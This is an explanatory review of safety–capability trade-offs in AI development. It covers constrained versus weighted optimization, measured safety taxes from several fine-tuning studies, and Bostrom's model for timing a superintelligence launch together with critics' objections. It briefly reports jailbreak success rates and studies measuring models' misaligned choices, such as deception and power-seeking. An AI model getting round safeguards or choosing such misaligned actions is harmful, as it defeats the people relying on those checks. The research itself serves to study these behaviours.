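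These extra constraints are minimums, so any option that dominates a qualifying option also qualifies. A search with positive weights therefore can't return a dominated option. Maximums don't guarantee this. If the analyst capped both scores at 42 to focus on the middle of the frontier, staged release would no longer qualify and the search could return the clumsy plan.

### When a constraint turns back into a weight

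Neural networks have too many adjustable numbers for many standard ways of handling constraints, so researchers often use a Lagrange multiplier instead. This is a weight on the constraint that the computer adjusts during the search. For a minimum safety score of 40, the computer maximizes

$$L(x, \lambda) = c(x) + \lambda\,(s(x) - 40), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

It raises $\lambda$ when safety is below 40 and lowers it when safety is above 40. But at any fixed $\lambda$, this is just a weighted sum with a constant subtracted, so staged release never wins:

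| Release plan | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Staged release | 47.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Hold for full safeguards | 30 | 60 | 90 |

If $\lambda$ starts below 1, the computer picks release now, which is 40 points short on safety, and raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, it picks the full hold, which has 60 points to spare, and lowers $\lambda$. It keeps switching, picking release now in about 60 percent of steps and the full hold in the rest. The average scores are 60 for capability and 40 for safety, so a developer that looked only at averages would think it had met the limit.

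The multiplier method's best estimate of the achievable capability is 60, the highest value of $L$ at $\lambda = 1$. The constraint method gives the true answer, 45. The 15-point difference is called the duality gap. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) notes that convex optimization problems have no such gap, but that the usual theory doesn't apply to the non-convex problems of machine learning.

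The same failure occurs in gradient-based training. In a blog post, Korshunova applies the multiplier method to a small model with a non-convex frontier. The search doesn't settle on the frontier, and some solutions ignore the constraint completely.

Changing how the multiplier is updated can help. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, includes a non-convex example in which no fixed penalty finds the right answer and ordinary multiplier updates don't converge. When the update uses the current violation as well as the accumulated one, with enough damping, the method finds the right answer at every limit tested. This can work because training changes a model in small steps, so the model can settle at a point that is not the best for any fixed multiplier. The new update would not help in the release example if the computer picked the plan with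 the highest $L$ at every step.

The augmented Lagrangian method adds an extra penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. *AL-CoLe* (2025) applies it to machine learning and notes that mathematicians originally proposed such methods to close the duality gap in non-convex problems. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) links it to the damped updates. If the multiplier starts at zero, the computer maximizes

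$$c(x) - \frac{\mu}{2}\,\max\{0,\; 40 - s(x)\}^2.$$

Release now scores $100 - 800\mu$, staged release scores 45 and the full hold scores 0, so staged release scores highest once $\mu$ is above about 0.07. The multiplier then stays at zero because staged release meets the limit. This works because the full hold gets no credit for the 60 points of safety it has above the minimum. With the ordinary multiplier, that credit puts the full hold ahead of staged release whenever $\lambda$ is high enough to rule out release now.

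The gap may also be small or absent if the model is flexible enough. According to *AL-CoLe*, earlier work bounds the gap by how closely a network can approximate an ideal function. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) argues similarly that a rich enough class of models in effect makes the problem convex, and cites a proof that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. But these results don't guarantee that a training run will meet its limit. They may rely on random policies, which can satisfy a limit on average while some outcomes violate it, and a zero gap across all cases doesn't guarantee success on a finite sample. They also don't apply to a choice among four release plans. A developer that trains with a multiplier should therefore test the finished model against the limit itself.

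### Tools for exploring a frontier

SURF, the program that picks new weights to space solutions evenly, normally uses weighted sums. Jiang and colleagues tested it on several problems and measured evenness by dividing the longest distance between neighbouring solutions by the shortest, so perfectly even spacing gives 1.

| Test | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure quickly | 17.2 | 1.5 |
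| Splitting time between fishing and collecting wood | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 75.0 | 3.8 |
| Training a language model to summarize posts | 5.9 | 2.9 |

In the language-model test, Jiang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to write summaries that scored well on both quality and factual accuracy. Each method produced six versions of the model, each with the same training budget. The area between the solutions and a fixed bad reference point, a common measure of how good a set of solutions is overall, was about 7 percent larger with SURF. The evidence for more even spacing is weaker than the ratio suggests, because the 2.9 has a standard deviation of 5.4 across batches of test prompts. A second measure of unevenness fell from 0.65 to 0.30 and varied much less.

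Evenly spaced solutions can still be inefficient. In the submarine test, Jiang and colleagues also averaged the parameters of the two extreme solutions in different proportions. The resulting solutions had a spacing ratio of 1.04, better than SURF's, but they were not on the frontier.

SURF can reach non-convex parts of a frontier if the analyst replaces the weighted sum with the Chebyshev method. Jiang and colleagues tried this on two artificial non-convex frontiers. With 16 evenly spaced weights, the weighted sum found only the two end points of each frontier, while the Chebyshev method found 16 different points. SURF then reduced the spacing ratios from 1.66 and 1.86 to 1.00. Their proof that SURF converges covers only weighted sums with two objectives, so the only evidence for the Chebyshev version so far is this experiment.

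ParetoChat helps a user search for a single option through conversation, rather than giving the developer a set of options to inspect, as SURF does. Gökhan Ceyhan developed ParetoChat at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. A language model turns the user's written request into a weighted sum, a constraint, a reference point or a strict order of priorities. Separate optimization software then finds an option, and the language model explains the result and asks for feedback.

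In one example, a user weighed cost against delivery time without having to state how much a minute was worth. The user first asked for a balance between the two. The language model chose equal weights, and the software found a plan costing 9,000 euros with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes and got 34 minutes for 25,000 euros. After the user complained about the cost and asked for something in between, the software found a plan with 35 minutes for 14,000 euros.

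Ceyhan tested the program with a simulated user, another language model that was shown its own value for each option but not the formula behind the values. *ParetoChat* compares the results with those of two established interactive methods. One uses reference points, and in the other, NIMBUS, the user specifies which objectives to improve and which may get worse. Ceyhan ran each method 30 times on each of four types of problem.

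ParetoChat's simulated user looked at 5 to 7 options on average, compared with about 9 to 25 for the other methods. When the hidden formula was a weighted sum, ParetoChat's results were often competitive with theirs. On two-objective problems about packing items under a weight limit, the user found its best option in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 22 for NIMBUS and 7 for the reference-point method.

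When the formula was nonlinear, ParetoChat had the largest average shortfall from the best option on all four types of problem. On packing problems with three objectives, its shortfall was 3.3 percent of the range between the best and worst efficient options, compared with 0.7 percent for the reference-point method. These results are relevant to a developer that prefers staged release, because its preferences are also nonlinear.

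Ceyhan also set the simulated user to try at least 15 times on the three-objective packing problems with a weighted-sum formula. This raised the number of runs that found the best option from 1 to 9, but more than doubled the program's running time, to about 11 minutes. None of these tests involved human users, who might give up sooner.

The program can also misread a request. In a trial on past data with 449 orders and 284 couriers, a user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay. Each time, the language model used a weighted sum, with weights on delay of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. It put delay strictly first only when the user named the method. The mistake made little difference in this case, because the third attempt had already reduced the total delay to 285 minutes and the correct method did no better.

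A similar mistake could matter much more in the release example. If a developer asked for a safety score of at least 40 and the language model turned this into a heavy weight on safety, the software would return the full hold instead of staged release. ParetoChat shows the user which method and numbers it chose, but the user would have to know the difference between a weight and a limit to spot the error.

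## Measured trade-offs in language models

Researchers can measure the trade-off in language models by training copies of one model in different ways and testing each copy. Their results show how much particular kinds of safety training have reduced capability.

### Drawing a frontier from test scores

A researcher draws a frontier by varying one setting, such as the weight on safety during training, the number of training steps, or the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. The researcher tests the model at each value on dangerous requests and capability questions, plots the two scores, and discards any version that another dominates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, varied the length of training. They saved a copy of the model after each epoch (one full pass through the training data) and drew the frontier through the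 undominated copies.

A frontier drawn this way covers only the versions that someone has trained, and a better training method could produce versions beyond it.

The safety tax is then a difference between two test scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\text{before}) - \Phi(\text{after}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's score on a capability test before or after safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on examples of safe answers. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to dangerous requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.3. The tax depended on the capability test:

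| Capability test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 67.3 | 57.1 | 10.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.1 | 70.0 | 1.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 22.9 | 24.6 | −1.7 |

The model therefore has no single safety tax. These figures also leave out any capability lost through safety training that Llama's developer had already done, because Sun and colleagues started from the released chat version.

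### Reasoning models and small updates

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the most advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable on safety as other models. Developers commonly respond by adding safety training after the reasoning training. Huang and colleagues (2025) did this by updating all of a model's parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, and found that it can substantially reduce reasoning ability. Safety examples with long reasoning did not fully prevent the loss.

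Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same kind of refusal data but restricted the update. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank fine-tuning, known as LoRA, leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-1 change to it needs only 8,192. Earlier research had suggested that refusing dangerous requests depends on only a few directions inside a model. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the 14-billion-parameter model in roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers, which could disturb its reasoning unnecessarily.

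Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this idea on three open reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They measured safety by having another model judge the responses to the 310 requests in StrongREJECT. They measured capability with tests of mathematics, science and programming, using eight answers to each question. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Low-rank fine-tuning made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. Scores dropped slightly in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on programming, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off frontier in mathematics and nearly the best in science.

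The comparison slightly favours the low-rank method, because its best copy was chosen from ten epochs and that of ordinary fine-tuning from five. If all the copies were equally good and had independent measurement errors, the best-looking of ten would on average appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it was, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. The real advantage is probably smaller, because copies from neighbouring epochs resemble each other, and it is unlikely to explain a pattern that holds across three models and several tests.

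A more serious limitation is that the method stopped working when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to a model whose main skill was following instructions. They theorize that the loss grows with the excess rank and shrinks as the existing skill occupies more dimensions. Reasoning occupies many dimensions, so it can tolerate some excess rank, while instruction following occupies fewer.

Sun and colleagues found a similar failure. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary updates and to 16.8 with low-rank ones. The low-rank version also lost more than half its score on GPQA, a test on which the reasoning models had held up well. How much a model loses therefore seems to depend on the starting model and the training data, as well as the skill being tested.

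### Keeping updates away from existing skills

Projection methods allow large updates but remove the parts most likely to damage other skills. Training follows a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the parameters to improve a score fastest. Suppose a model has two parameters, its safety gradient is $(3, 4)$, and its capability depends only on the first parameter. Removing the first component leaves $(0, 4)$, which still improves safety but doesn't affect capability.

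Sun and colleagues do this with gradients from small sets of general questions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span those gradients, the safety gradient $g$ becomes

$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g.$$

This protects the chosen skills only for small steps, so the program recalculates the directions as training proceeds. After both stages of safety training, Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, scored 97.1 on StrongREJECT, up from 44.8, but lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 2.9 on MMLU. On Llama, projection reduced the IFEval loss from 24.0 points to 9.6, but the model ended up less safe than with ordinary training, scoring 45.8 instead of 59.4 on WildChat, another safety test.

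Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply projection to the signals inside the model. Let $K$ hold the signals that reach a matrix $W$ when the model works on general questions. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

and the matrix gives the same output on those questions as before. Directions that satisfy this are said to lie in the null space of $K$. Real data rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the method also treats directions with very weak signals as free. With 1,000 general examples to find these directions, Qwen2.5-7B became safer on all seven safety tests and lost at most 0.04 points on any of seven capability tests. Some of the results were:

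| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, successful attacks | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench, successful attacks | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 24.1% | 24.1% |

The largest loss was 2.9 points, on an instruction-following test with Llama 3 8B. Projection seems to move the frontier outward, but a trade-off remains within the method. When Niu and colleagues treated more directions as free, the models became safer but less capable, and when they used more general examples to find the directions, the reverse happened.

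The tax can also be extra training time. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although mixing in general training data took over four hours.

Another approach is to change the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that was about 1 percent synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving well. On questions offering an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and on questions whose scenarios the documents did not cover, it fell from 40 to 6 percent. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points, a small loss but larger than those Niu and colleagues reported for Qwen.

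### Weights, constraints and combined gradients

These methods differ in how they limit changes to a model. Developers also have to decide how to combine objectives during training. Fixed weights are simplest, but an objective with a much larger gradient can dominate the update. Suppose the capability gradient is $(4, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $(0, 1)$. Weights of 1/2 each give the step $(2, 0.5)$, which improves capability 16 times as fast as safety.

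Combined-gradient methods recalculate the weights at each step. A standard version chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. In the example, it gives capability a weight of 1/17 and safety 16/17, and both objectives then improve at the same rate. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest average is zero and training stops. This can happen on a non-convex stretch of the frontier, so these methods can reach options that no weighted sum selects, but the developer has little control over which option it gets.

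The calculation is expensive for models with billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose a cheaper version called PAMA. For each objective, it uses a number called the advantage, which measures how much better an answer is than expected, and it replaces negative advantages with zero. The formula then reduces to taking the smallest advantage:

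| Advantage on objectives A and B | Equal weights | PAMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −1 | 1 | 0 |

PAMA therefore encourages an answer only if it is better than expected on every objective. The Chebyshev method similarly scores an option by its weakest attribute.

He and Maghsudi trained a model with 125 million parameters to write long, positive film reviews, one with 1.5 billion to write long, funny answers, and one with 7 billion to write long, harmless answers. Their method, PAMA, did better than fixed weights and an older combined-gradient method in all three experiments. In the humour experiment, fixed weights increased length but barely improved humour. But the main results are training curves that include only one set of fixed weights, and other weights might have closed some of the gap. None of the objectives measures capability, since a longer answer is not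 necessarily more useful.

He and Maghsudi also prove that PAMA converges to a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. This guarantee is weak because if length can't improve any further, putting all the weight on length satisfies the condition, even if harmlessness could still improve.

Constraints give the developer more control. Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), develops MOPO, which applies the constraint method to language models. Raising the minimum for harmlessness step by step traces out a frontier. A separate paper on the method, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), reports that MOPO recovers the true frontier on artificial problems and matches or beats other methods on real data. The paper leaves a rigorous theoretical analysis to future work.

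Constraints don't guarantee good results. Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with SafeRLHF, an established method that maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 13.8 to 32.3 percent, and the score on MATH fell from 74.8 to 44.6. Training on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences did less damage, with an attack success rate of 18.7 percent and a MATH score of 74.4. This is poor evidence against constraints in general, because Niu and colleagues' own method is also designed to find the safest model that meets a constraint, which is that capability stays within a small tolerance of the original model's.

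So far, the evidence doesn't favour one family of methods. The experiments use different models, objectives and training data, and how well each method is implemented may matter more than whether it uses weights or constraints.

### Does the scoring rule change the winner?

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, tested this on harnesses, the code around a language model that writes its prompts, directs its calls and reads its answers. Their program, MoMHa, searches for harnesses that are accurate, safe and cheap. They measure cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. They ranked 14 systems, including several versions of MoMHa, under eight scoring rules. MoMHa's own ranks were:

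| Scoring rule | Synthetic tests | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy × safety ÷ logarithm of tokens | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with safety scored separately for each task | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy × safety | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, with four different weights on accuracy | 1 | 2 each time |
| Count based on dominance | 1 | 3 |

Mukherjee and Tanjim conclude that the scoring formula doesn't determine their ranking. That is fair for the synthetic tests, but on the public benchmarks five of the eight rules put another system first, so a developer using one of those rules to choose a single system would have chosen differently. The choice may have mattered little, since the two systems that beat MoMHa on the dominance count were other versions of the same program. All eight rules also use the same measurements, so agreement between them can't reveal a mistake in the safety test.

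A frontier can show that a system is useful even when a ranking puts it last. Mukherjee and Tanjim measured how much of the space of possible scores each of 15 systems covered. DSPy, an existing tool for improving prompts, covered the least because it used so many tokens. Yet it added the most space that no other system covered, because it was unusually accurate. Someone with a large budget might pick DSPy after looking at the frontier, but would probably discard it if they saw only the ranking.

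Measuring gains as percentages can let one test dominate a summary score, as happens in Sun and colleagues' paper. Their score is the average percentage change over ten tests of safety and capability. For Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary training on example answers, the average gain is 33.9 percent, and WildChat alone contributes 30.1 percentage points of that. The model's WildChat score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, which counts as a gain of 301 percent because the starting score was low. Sun and colleagues advise reading the summary alongside the individual results.

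Changing the scale makes little difference to the winner here. Projection comes first in all six comparisons on the percentage scale. With an average of the raw scores, it still comes first in five, and low-rank fine-tuning wins the sixth by only 0.06 points.

### Do measured frontiers bend inward?

Most of this research asks which method has the better frontier, and pays little attention to whether the frontier has a non-convex stretch. Sun and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. They tested 16 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including the original. On StrongREJECT and IFEval, eight are efficient:

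| Version | StrongREJECT | IFEval | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.59 | 67.28 | Yes |
| Preference pairs, with general data | 57.28 | 64.51 | No |
| Example answers, averaged with the original | 77.34 | 63.96 | No |
| Preference pairs, with projection | 85.89 | 63.77 | Yes |
| Example answers, with projection | 94.81 | 60.26 | Yes |
| Example answers | 97.27 | 57.12 | Yes |
| Both stages | 99.87 | 43.25 | Yes |
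| Both stages, low-rank | 99.93 | 16.82 | Yes |

The two unsupported versions fall below the straight line between the original and the version trained on preference pairs with projection, by 2.7 and 0.8 IFEval points at the same safety scores. No weighted sum of the safety and IFEval scores would select either version.

These gaps are too small to establish a non-convex stretch. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. The version with the larger gap is only 0.7 points safer than the original, so a small error in the safety score could mean that the original dominates it. On the same two tests, only three of the 16 versions of Qwen2.5-7B are efficient, and all three are supported.

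A proper test would need more data. Suppose two versions have safety scores $a$ and $b$, and a third has a capability score exactly halfway between theirs and a safety score of $m$. The frontier bends inward at the third version if

$$d = \frac{a+b}{2} - m$$

is positive. If each safety score has an independent standard error $\sigma$, the standard error of $d$ is about $1.22\sigma$. With 310 questions and scores near 50 percent, that is about 3.5 points, so a gap would have to be about 7 points to stand out clearly from noise. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 3,750 questions. Using the same questions for every version would probably reduce the noise, but differences between training runs would add to it.

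The published evidence discussed here therefore doesn't show whether language models' trade-off frontiers have non-convex stretches larger than measurement error. Jiang and colleagues' result about outward-bending frontiers doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't cover test scores. Safeguards against repeated attacks would be a good place to look for such stretches, since protection can rise sharply near the strictest settings.

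A developer that has already trained a dozen versions doesn't need to resolve this question, because it can list the efficient versions, as in the table, and choose one directly. The frontier's shape matters more when the developer uses a weighted sum to guide training, because training may then never produce the versions in between.

### What the test scores leave out

A model that refuses requests on a test may still be dangerous. Xue and Mirzasoleiman deliberately left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Sun and colleagues tried an automated jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B after training it on example answers with projection. The model scored 87.4 on StrongREJECT, but the jailbreak succeeded 26 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the original model. Measured safety therefore depends heavily on the test.

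One kind of safety can also improve while another gets worse. After Tice and colleagues gave their best-behaved models standard safety training, the models chose misaligned actions slightly more often. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the synthetic documents, which were about risks such as deception and power-seeking, and the later training, which concentrated on misuse and toxic language. A developer that measured only refusals could miss such a change. Even a deception test measures only what a model chooses in a written scenario, not the probability of catastrophe.

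A measured capability loss is better understood as an upper estimate of the loss required to reach a given safety score, since a better training method can reduce it. On StrongREJECT and IFEval, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with projection in both stages dominates 13 of the other 15 versions. Those 13 versions were inside the frontier, and much of their apparent capability loss came from the training method.

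Finally, the models in these training experiments are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on IFEval after training on example answers:

| Parameters | Tax with ordinary training | Tax with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.4 | −1.3 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The tax from ordinary training shows no steady trend with model size. With projection, it rises slightly as models get larger, but the differences are within measurement error. Three small models from one family are a poor basis for predicting the tax on the largest models. Larger models may be better able to learn from a safety update without losing other skills, but they may also have dangerous abilities that require much stronger safeguards.

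## Choosing how long to delay a release

A developer with a finished model can release it now or spend more time making it safer. Waiting lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but users go without the model, and everyone stays exposed to dangers it might have reduced. One way to choose a date is to convert all these effects into a single unit, such as years of life, and find the date with the highest total. Like a weighted sum, this requires an exchange rate between safety and everything else. The other way is to set limits on risk and delay, as in the constraint method, and look for a plan that meets them.

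### Waiting while the chance of success grows

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimal model of the first kind that Binder published in 2021. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which a developer could launch at any time. A successful launch ends the danger from other causes, and a failed one is a catastrophe. Let $m$ be the yearly hazard from other causes before the launch, and let $p(t)$ be the chance that a launch at time $t$ succeeds. The chance of surviving until the launch and then succeeding is

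$$W(t) = e^{-mt}\,p(t), \qquad W'(t) = e^{-mt}\,[\,p'(t) - m\,p(t)\,].$$

Waiting a little longer therefore helps as long as

$$\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)} > m.$$

The developer should wait as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of success exceeds the background hazard rate, and launch when the two rates are equal. For example, if the chance of success is growing by 3 percent a year and the background hazard is 2.5 percent a year, the developer should wait.

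Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 20 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year, so that it is $q(t) = 0.2\,e^{-0.5t}$. Background mortality is 2.5 percent a year. The chance of success is $1-q$ and grows by $0.5q$ a year, so the best moment to launch is when

$$\frac{0.5\,q}{1-q} = 0.025, \qquad q = \frac{0.025}{0.525} \approx 4.8\%.$$

The risk reaches this level after $\ln(4.2)/0.5$, or about 2.9 years.

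| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving until launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| 2.9 | 4.8% | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 77.9% | 77.8% |

A ten-year wait makes the launch almost safe but is worse than launching at once, because 22 percent of people die of other causes during the wait. Launching a year before or after the best date worsens the outcome by less than one percentage point.

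The best delay depends much more on whose survival the background hazard describes. A rate of 2.5 percent a year fits an average person with 40 years left to live. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity would use the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the developer should wait about 9.2 years, until the risk had fallen to 0.2 percent.

### Counting years of life

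Bostrom takes the point of view of people alive today and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

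$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad x < 97\%.$$

The threshold is high because the life expected after success is 35 times as long as the life at stake. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch at a risk of 90 percent.

Bostrom's timing model adds that option. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$ be the death rates before and after a successful launch. The risk of failure starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$. Expected remaining years of life are

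$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\frac{1 - p_0 e^{-rt}}{m_1},$$

where the first term counts years before the launch and the second counts years after it. The best date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if this is negative. In the example above, this formula puts the launch only about three weeks later than Binder's condition does, because the years before launch are such a small part of the total.

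The next table lists some of Bostrom's results. The rates are yearly, so "50%" means that the risk halves every year, which is faster than in the example.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
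| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is slow, people risk dying while they wait and gain little safety. If it is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting isn't worthwhile. With an initial risk of 50 percent, it is best under the formula to launch at once if the risk falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

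### Discounting, quality of life and late pauses

In these results, a year of life in the distant future has the same weight as one today. Someone who discounts future years at 3 percent a year would value the 1,400-year life at about 33 years and the 40-year life at about 18. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching then drops from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting also lengthens many of the waits. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

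A better life after the launch, by contrast, justifies accepting more risk. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, the threshold rises from 44 to 72 percent, and if it would be ten times as good, to 94 percent. But when waiting makes the launch safer, even an infinitely good life doesn't always justify launching now. At a 3 percent discount rate, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, someone offered such a life should still wait if the current risk is above 34 percent, because the better chance of getting it outweighs the delay. When the gap in quality is large, discounting can also favor launching earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

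Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom represents this caution with a utility curve that gives less value to each additional year. If the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and life after the launch is twice as good, this caution changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years, when the risk is still about 18 percent.

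Safety progress probably won't happen at a constant speed. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. Whether the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and pausing before its full release.

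A developer can use safety tests to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know the initial risk and runs a test each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can reveal a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises in both cases because the developer can launch sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly. Testing loses this benefit if the developer will launch whatever the results.

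### Objections to the calculation

The most serious objection is that the calculation ignores people who have not been born. If a launch kills everyone, it also prevents all future generations from existing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission striking because Bostrom's earlier work put those generations at the centre. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Häggström argues that the restriction lets him publish a case for haste and disown it when challenged. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told other critics that he would not defend a perspective that leaves out future generations as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately.

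Even a modest concern for future people justifies a much longer wait. A commenter in the same discussion recoded the model and found that one of the published waiting times should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3. The commenter then supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent falling by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from about 1,120 to 1,008 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent under Bostrom's formula. The case for an early launch in this example therefore requires giving future people almost no weight.

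Bostrom's critics also doubt that life-years capture what living people want. Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. In his answer on families, Bostrom considers only relatives who are already alive. He argues that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, while concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and that the two may roughly cancel out.

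How strongly people care about humanity's distant future is disputed. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. None of this evidence shows what chance of extinction people would accept for a longer life.

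Häggström thinks a developer should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before it launches superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When Kulveit complained that Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision but an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it, and that the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. This partly answers Häggström. It is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the result without asking anyone.

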